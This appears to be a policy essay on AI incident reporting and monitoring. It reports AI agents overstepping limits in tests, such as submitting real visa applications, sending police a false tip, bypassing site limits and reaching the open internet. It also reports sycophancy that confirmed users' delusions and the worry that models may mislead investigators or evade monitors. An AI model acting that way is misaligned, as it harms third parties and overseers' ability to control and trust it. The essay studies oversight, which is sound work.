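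Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so it isn't surprising that nobody had found them by chance. Anthropic looked for them because its competitor OpenAI had made a public disclosure. A confidential report to a regulator would have prompted the same search only if the regulator had passed on the warning.

Voluntary disclosure was still incomplete. Mission Local cites a later Reuters report that tied OpenAI to another incident, in which agents took over a German website in May. OpenAI had not previously disclosed the incident.

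### The visa applications

Anthropic's October disclosure concerned less dramatic failures. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been breached.

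Anthropic discovered the visa applications in late September. Reviews of the test transcripts uncovered them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The company told the State Department on 8 October and published a report the next day, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not name the agencies because some of those affected asked it not to.

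The same report described a false tip about an unsolved homicide that another model had sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew anything was wrong. The tip went undiscovered for about ten weeks, and the first visa application for roughly four months. The company then took perhaps two weeks to tell the agencies, which might have met even a 15-day deadline. Reading the transcripts sooner could have shortened the delay by months, compared with some days for a stricter deadline.

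*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports that Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny quotes the company saying access will stay off until its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". This should prevent a repeat in testing, but it doesn't change what a model does when a practice form fails to load. Customers also use Claude on the live internet, where Anthropic cannot simply cut the connection.

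Changing the instructions would probably be an even narrower fix. In the homicide case, Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not mentioned submitting forms. A developer can add a rule about forms and still fail to anticipate the next unwanted action.

#### The federal response

On the day Anthropic published its report, a White House task force said AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm. It called this "not optional", but Curi and colleagues note that it did not explain how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be.

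Three federal agencies followed with voluntary guidance, which Hoefer describes in detail. The guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected, but not if an attacker directed the agent, for instance through a prompt injection. The guidance also covers near misses, which are events that create a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one.

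Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident, so the guidance covers a case that California's law would almost certainly miss. But the guidance and the law both focus mainly on powerful agents that escape their developers' control. A chatbot that tells a patient to take the wrong dose has not escaped its developer's control. If companies follow the guidance, officials will learn much more about escaped agents than about bad advice, even if bad advice does more harm in total.

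### Crashes with driver assistance

US car regulators have collected mandatory reports for longer. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes that involve driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human driver supervises. A crash can qualify if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's first summary, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes over about ten months, including 273 in Teslas and 90 in Hondas.

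These figures don't show that Tesla's system was the most dangerous. NHTSA had not adjusted them for the number of cars or the miles they drove, and it warned that carmakers differ in how much they know about crashes. Some cars automatically send their maker data, called telemetry, about a crash and whether the assistance system was on. Other makers may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them. A maker with better telemetry can therefore report more crashes even if its cars are no less safe.

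Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes in a year. One learns of 90 through telemetry, and the other learns of 20 from its customers. The public record would show 90 crashes for the first and 20 for the second, though both had 100. If the first then halved its crashes, it would report 45 and still look more than twice as dangerous as the second. A regulator that ranked companies by their reports could therefore punish a company for detecting more of its crashes.

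AI developers differ in the same way. In a later and much larger search, Anthropic went through 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which models had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A company that kept no transcripts could not have found any. When KQED covered the Hugging Face break-in, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and KQED cautioned that other developers' silence didn't mean they had none. Meta disclosed incidents of its own soon afterwards.

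Changes in reporting rules can also distort the record, because the number of reported crashes can fall even if the roads are no safer. In June 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting the more serious crashes from one day to five, and stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing. For fully self-driving cars, NHTSA excluded crashes with very minor damage, which may account for part of the estimated fall in their crash reports per mile between 2024 and 2025.

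Even with these faults, the crash record is more useful than anything the AI laws are likely to produce soon. It includes many crashes in which nobody died, and NHTSA publishes the data except for details that companies claim are confidential, so outside researchers can look for patterns and argue about them. They can't do this with confidential reports that cover only catastrophes, and a year without a catastrophe would produce no reports.

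### The case for wider duties

GovAI argues that existing AI laws do not reliably make companies report serious failures or learn from them. It points out that the public heard about the 2026 incidents from companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators. In its brief, GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The extended rules would cover the Hugging Face break-in and, depending on the wording, the visa applications.

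OpenAI also wants California to widen SB 53, although it opposed the state's earlier, stricter bill. Its proposal is narrower than GovAI's. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes the proposal as covering conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and "compromise the third party’s confidential information". The Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify. The visa applications and the homicide tip probably would not, because the models sent them through forms that anyone could use.

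A wider duty to report would not settle what happens after a report is made. GovAI recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases and rules on which data developers must keep. It also recommends that developers plan how to fix failures, that someone check whether they carry out those plans, and that the lessons be shared with the rest of the industry. These last three proposals matter most for repair, because under the current laws a developer could report a fault on time and never fix it.

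Investigators also need information that rarely becomes public. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose that developers keep logs of an agent's activity, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used. They divide the causes of an incident into three kinds:

- System factors, such as the training data or the developer's standing instructions.
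- Contextual factors, such as an unclear task or a tool that stops working.
- Cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request or choosing a bad action.

In the visa case, the broken practice form was a contextual factor, and the agent's decision to use the real form was a cognitive error. The model's training may have made that decision more likely, which would be a system factor. Each suggests a different fix: a more reliable practice form, a check before the agent submits anything, or different training. A news story that reports only the 20 applications gives engineers elsewhere little help in choosing a fix.

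In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang (2026) object to the focus on a few large developers. They argue that New York's law selects models by the money and computing power used to train them, which are poor indicators of the risk from an agent. They would instead look at how independently the agent acts, where people use it and what tools it has.

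Matias and Zhang want reports from every level of the supply chain, including the companies that build products on a model. Their argument is strongest for open models, which anyone can download and run, because the original developer can't see what happens on someone else's computer. A law that requires reports only from the developer will miss most incidents with these models. They also warn that AI models may have learned in training to mislead investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. If so, an agent's own account of an incident would be weak evidence without independent logs.

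### Objections to wider duties

Wider reporting duties would create more work for the companies that prepare reports and the officials who read them. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 as a response to demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical ones. California's emergency services office similarly told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

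The worry about volume is reasonable, but it applies more to trivial near misses than to the events of 2026. A near miss has no obvious boundary, so a company that feared a fine might report every odd thing an agent did. Officials would then have more reports than they could handle, as open-source maintainers did even with valid ones. But when an agent breaks into another company, the risk is no longer hypothetical, and the known cases were few enough for a small office to read. A law could require prompt reports of serious incidents and only periodic totals of minor ones. California already has something like this periodic reporting for internal risks. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

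Secrecy is a more serious obstacle to fixing failures. Neither state law requires incident reports to be published, and the California Legislature included formal findings in SB 53 to justify limits on public access. EU reports go to several authorities, and *A pragmatic classification framework* notes that nobody has a duty to combine or publish them. There are good reasons to withhold some details, such as a security hole that others could still use. But if the whole report stays secret, a second company can make the same mistake without knowing that the first has already found the cause. Anthropic's review of its test runs shows how important it can be to hear about another company's failure.

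Companies may also write less candid reports if they expect the reports to be used in court. Hoefer explains that a useful report describes what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, and a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. The legal risk is real, since California's attorney general announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mission Local.

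GovAI proposes trying out a safe harbor, a rule that gives some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly. Full immunity could let a careless company escape responsibility just by filing a report. A narrower rule could keep the report itself out of court but let victims prove the same facts from other evidence.

It is hard to know how much the fear of lawsuits reduces companies' candour. It doesn't prevent every disclosure, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed serious failures that, as far as anyone has shown, no US law forced them to make public. It may have more influence on what a disclosure leaves out. OpenAI let outsiders study its agents' behaviour in detail but asked them to avoid questions about its safeguards and its own response, which are the questions a court would be most likely to ask.

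## What automated monitoring and user ratings detect

A legal duty to report failures helps only if companies know about the failures. Automated monitoring can find failures that nobody has complained about, because a developer can run a classifier over every conversation, including those the user was happy with. Many chatbots also let users rate each answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the developer can see what those users thought at the time.

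### How monitoring works

A typical monitoring system has five steps.

1. Sampling: the developer decides which conversations to check. To catch dangerous users, it has to check nearly all of them. To measure how common a failure is, a random sample is enough.
2. Screening: a small, cheap model discards conversations that are almost certainly irrelevant.
3. Classification: a larger model rates the conversations that remain.
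4. Human review: staff read the conversations with the worst ratings.
5. Action: if a case passes a set threshold, the company bans the user, calls the police or asks engineers to change the model.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated monitoring for threats of violence. Automated tools flag a conversation, and trained reviewers read it in context, along with any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. These decisions all concern the user, so if ChatGPT also gave a bad answer, the engineers who train it need to be told about that separately.

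### Why most flags can be false

Serious failures are rare, so even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 0.076% of conversations with Claude had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. A classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 68,000 correctly and about 1 million by mistake. The 90% is close to the rate measured for the study's own screening model, but the 1% is an assumption.

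| | Conversations per day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 76,000 | about 68,000 |
| All others | 99,924,000 | about 1,000,000 |

Only about 6% of the flags would be correct. If staff spent two minutes on each flag, the company would need roughly 4,400 people reading for eight hours a day.

A second model can recheck the flags. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 62,000 true flags and 10,000 false ones would remain, so 86% would be correct. But the two models would probably share some mistakes. For example, both could wrongly flag a novelist's dialogue for a paranoid character. Each check also misses some real cases, and in this example the two together would miss 19% of them.

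The developer could instead flag only the clearest cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) repeatedly revised a monitor for models that cheat on tests to make it produce fewer false positives, and it treats the resulting counts as lower limits. Stricter flagging keeps the workload manageable but is most likely to miss subtle failures. Monitoring can therefore favour blatant failures, much as news coverage does.

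False alarms also make it hard to measure how common a failure is. If p is the true rate, s the share of real cases that the classifier catches and f its false alarm rate, then

share flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × f

p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

In the example, the classifier flags 1.068% of conversations, and the formula correctly gives a true rate of 0.076%. But if the developer thought the false alarm rate was 0.9% instead of 1%, it would estimate a true rate of 0.19%. If it thought the rate was 1.1%, the estimate would be negative. To measure a false alarm rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point, the developer would have to label about 38,000 harmless conversations by hand, and even that would not be precise enough to rule out these errors.

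### A study of 1.5 million conversations

The 0.076% comes from a random sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act in ways they might regret. They call this "disempowerment potential".

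Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" and summarized the worrying ones. Software grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading individual conversations.

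| What Claude could distort | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude to decide what is right | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

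The researchers compared Opus's ratings with human labels, and over 95% were within one level. The screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered. The whole process must have a false alarm rate far below the 1% in the example, because it rated only 0.076% of conversations severe.

However, agreement within one level is a loose standard for the severe cases, because it counts a moderate conversation that Opus rated severe as a success. Moderate distortion of beliefs is more than five times as common as severe distortion, so if Opus had wrongly rated just 5% of the moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up about a quarter of the cases it rated severe. The estimate is good enough to show that severe cases are a small share of conversations but a large number in total, but I would not rely on it for much more precision.

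The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate for software development was under 1%, although software accounted for around 40% of all conversations. A programmer usually finds out that an answer was wrong when the program fails, but someone who asks whether a partner is manipulative has no such test, and Claude has heard only that person's side.

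In a smaller number of conversations, the user seemed to have acted on the distortion (0.048% for beliefs and 0.018% for actions). Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others had sent messages that Claude wrote and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because the researchers could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it.

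The study covers one company's consumer product for one week. It mostly measures the potential for harm, and many people presumably ignored what Claude told them.

### Higher ratings for riskier conversations

The researchers ran the same analysis on conversations that users had rated. According to Anthropic, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, values or actions. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted on a distorted value judgement or sent a message that wasn't really theirs. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated the conversations favourably.

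This exception makes sense. Someone who sends an ex-partner a message written by Claude may get an angry reply within the hour, but someone who has become convinced that his neighbours are spying on him may never get a clear sign that he was wrong. He may also be grateful to the chatbot for agreeing with him.

A developer that used ratings to decide what to fix would therefore treat some of its worst conversations as successes. Training on ratings could make the problem worse by rewarding the model for similar answers. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Anthropic-style training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness did not reliably stop it from choosing the more disempowering answer.

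Complaint channels miss these failures for much the same reason. Users typically asked for the judgement or the script ("am I wrong?", "write this for me") and accepted what they got, so they saw no reason to complain. In the model of reporting, these cases fail at detection, before they reach attribution or disclosure. A user who regrets the outcome months later is unlikely to look up the old conversation and press thumbs-down.

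Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mostly check single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. The Brooks transcript is an extreme example of one.

Ratings are also a poor guide to trends. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic can't explain the rise, but users may have had fewer simple errors to report as models improved. For example, suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 500 contain simple errors. If the simple errors fall to 100, the total falls to 600, and the disempowering share rises from 2% to 3.3% even though there are still only 20 such conversations.

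### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users had liked in a trial, then withdrew it within days. The update combined several training changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

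Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. The safety tests focused on malicious users and on high-stakes questions such as those about suicide. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, even though the company's written principles discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

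The only warning came from employees who spend time talking to each new model. Some of them thought this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good metrics than to their unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Over the weekend after the update launched, OpenAI staff monitored early usage, internal signals and feedback from users, many of whom were posting examples publicly. OpenAI rolled the update back based on this evidence.

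OpenAI doesn't explain why users approved of the model in the trial but complained after the launch. One reason may be that an average can hide a strongly unhappy minority. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer a more flattering model, 30% don't notice and 10% find it alarming. The average rating could easily go up. After a launch to hundreds of millions of people, the alarmed 10% would be tens of millions, any of whom could post a screenshot.

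OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. These changes address the cause more directly than the rollback, which removed one bad update but left in place the process that had approved it. They still depend on someone at the company being willing to delay a popular model because of testers' impressions.

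### Claude's degraded answers

A few months later, Anthropic had the opposite problem when users noticed a failure that its tests had missed. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September. According to The Decoder, the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and sometimes made the system choose lower-quality responses than it should have.

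Users complained that Claude's answers were inconsistent, but the inconsistency at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The bugs responsible were also hard to trace because Anthropic runs Claude on three types of hardware and the symptoms differed between them. In one case, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

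Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety tests and small trial releases to catch such problems. These missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it could still reach the right final answer in a test. The company's privacy rules, which restrict access to users' conversations, made the complaints harder to investigate. Engineers identified the causes only after many reports.

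Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that by 12 September, about five weeks after the trouble began, the company had found all three causes and introduced a remedy for each. For one bug, engineers replaced an approximate method of selecting likely next words with an exact one, accepting a slight loss of efficiency. This fix was general because it removed the faulty calculation instead of correcting particular answers.

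Complaints worked in this case because the failure annoyed people. Someone who uses Claude for programming every day has a good idea of how well it normally works and can see when the code is broken. Complaints would probably have been much less useful if the bugs had made Claude slightly more agreeable.

### When a company detects a failure and doesn't repair it

Finding a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In early 2025, researchers at OpenAI and MIT studied heavy users of ChatGPT. One idea from the work was to suggest a break to people in very long sessions. The researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team to adopt it, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. According to a news report on the MIT Media Lab's website, OpenAI took up the suggestion only months later, after hearing how severely some users had suffered.

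A reminder to take a break takes little effort to add and is easy to reverse, so it shouldn't need evidence as strong as retraining the model would, though the colleagues' doubts may have been reasonable.

Lack of staff is another obstacle. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others go to "a small team". Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of messages and can't keep up. We would expect this from the base rates. If a classifier produces a million flags a day and the team can read 5,000, the order in which the team reads them matters more than the classifier's accuracy.

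Users who report harmful answers themselves may not fare much better. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful content through the company's form for European users. OpenAI responded to only one, according to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. All the reports came from one test account, and a company can act on a report without replying, so the result is better evidence of how OpenAI treats people who report problems than of what it fixes.

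#### The Tumbler Ridge account

The most serious known case involves a mass shooting in February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), police alleged that the 18-year-old attacker shot dead eight people, wounded about 25 others and then killed herself.

OpenAI's automated system flagged the B.C. mass shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, before the shooting, and human reviewers looked at it. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that staff considered telling the police but banned the account instead. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral to police.

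Monitoring had therefore worked up to the decision about whether to call the police. The classifier flagged the right account, a person read the conversations, and the company banned the user. But the case did not meet the threshold for calling the police, and a ban does little about a person who may be dangerous offline.

The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found her second account only after the police had released her name. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, September 2026) covered a *Mother Jones* investigation, which found that she had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months. If the headline is right that ChatGPT also gave her specific advice, its answers were a failure too, and banning an account does not correct them.

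OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to treat the risk as imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts also help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the June 2025 account today, it would refer the account to the police.

Her letter suggests that this change began several months before she wrote it, and so probably before the shooting. If so, OpenAI does not seem to have rechecked the accounts it had already banned. Reviewing old cases whenever the criteria change would be an obvious improvement, since the company has already done the hard part of finding them.

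Hindsight makes it easy to judge the original decision too harshly. Many people write about violence, and very few of them attack anyone. With a looser threshold, more harmless people will be reported to the police, which could frighten or endanger them and might discourage others from talking about violent thoughts at all. To say whether the June decision was unreasonable, we would need to know how many similar accounts the reviewers saw and what those accounts contained.

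Outsiders can't currently find this out. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a court to review the B.C. privacy commissioner's order to hand over documents about the case.

In 2026, OpenAI also began carrying short summaries of safety concerns from one ChatGPT conversation to later ones, so that the model can take earlier warning signs into account. This addresses harm that builds up over time, which a check on single messages would miss. In OpenAI's tests across multiple conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, which could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations.

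### What monitoring misses

A classifier can find only the kind of failure it was built for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so the company did not see how widespread disturbing conversations were. IET's *OpenAI reveals data on ChatGPT users showing signs of crisis* notes that when OpenAI did measure them, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of weekly users and signs of suicidal planning in 0.15%.

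A more open-ended search could reduce this problem. OpenAI's alignment blog describes how AI judges review millions of conversations, explain what went wrong and estimate the effect on the user. The judges found failures that users had complained about, failures that showed only in a slight change of tone, and some that users apparently never noticed. Because the judges start from the effect on the user, they can find problems that the company's written rules don't clearly cover. But they may share the blind spots of the models they review. If a preference model can favour a disempowering answer, an AI judge might approve of one too.

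Differences in accuracy between languages can also distort the results. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of bad answers in English and 60% in Spanish, and the true failure rate is the same in both. The developer would then measure a failure rate a third lower in Spanish, and might focus on fixing failures in English. OpenAI's judges work in multiple languages, but a developer would have to test their accuracy in each one to rule this out.

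Much of the harm happens outside the conversation. A classifier can detect that a chatbot gave the wrong voting deadline only if it has the right one to compare it with, and it can't detect whether the user missed the vote. It also can't detect the effect on other people, such as the girls in Almendralejo whose classmates made fake nude images of them. If someone runs an open model on their own computer, the developer usually doesn't see how it is used.

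The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models are also becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

### Random samples as a check on other channels

In a random sample, every conversation is equally likely to be included, whether or not anyone complained about it, so a developer can use the sample to estimate what its other channels miss.

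Suppose staff take a random 100,000 of a day's 100 million conversations and find 76 in which the model confirmed a delusion and 20 in which it insulted the user. Each conversation in the sample represents 1,000, so the model confirmed a delusion in an estimated 76,000 conversations that day and insulted the user in an estimated 20,000. On the same day, 38 users complain about the model confirming a delusion and 2,000 about an insult.

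| | Estimated cases | Complaints | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed delusions | 76,000 | 38 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Insults | 20,000 | 2,000 | 1 in 10 |

Insults are about a quarter as common as confirmed delusions, but if the company relied on complaints alone, it would think they were over 50 times as common. Given the sample size, the number of delusions could be anywhere from about 59,000 to 93,000, but even the low end is well above the number of insults.

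A developer can check its monitoring in the same way, by having staff read a sample of the conversations that the classifier did not flag. If staff read only flagged conversations, they can learn how many flags are false but not how many failures the classifier missed.

Sampling reduces privacy because a person or a program has to examine conversations that gave no reason for suspicion. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports, based on leaked documents, that people already read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those prompts contain sensitive personal information. Grouped summaries like those in the Claude study are less intrusive, but researchers then have to trust a model's description of what happened.

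Random samples are also inefficient for finding very rare failures. A developer would need to sample about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a failure that occurs in one conversation in 10 million. The developer is much more likely to hear about such a failure from a bug hunter who went looking for it or from the person it harmed.
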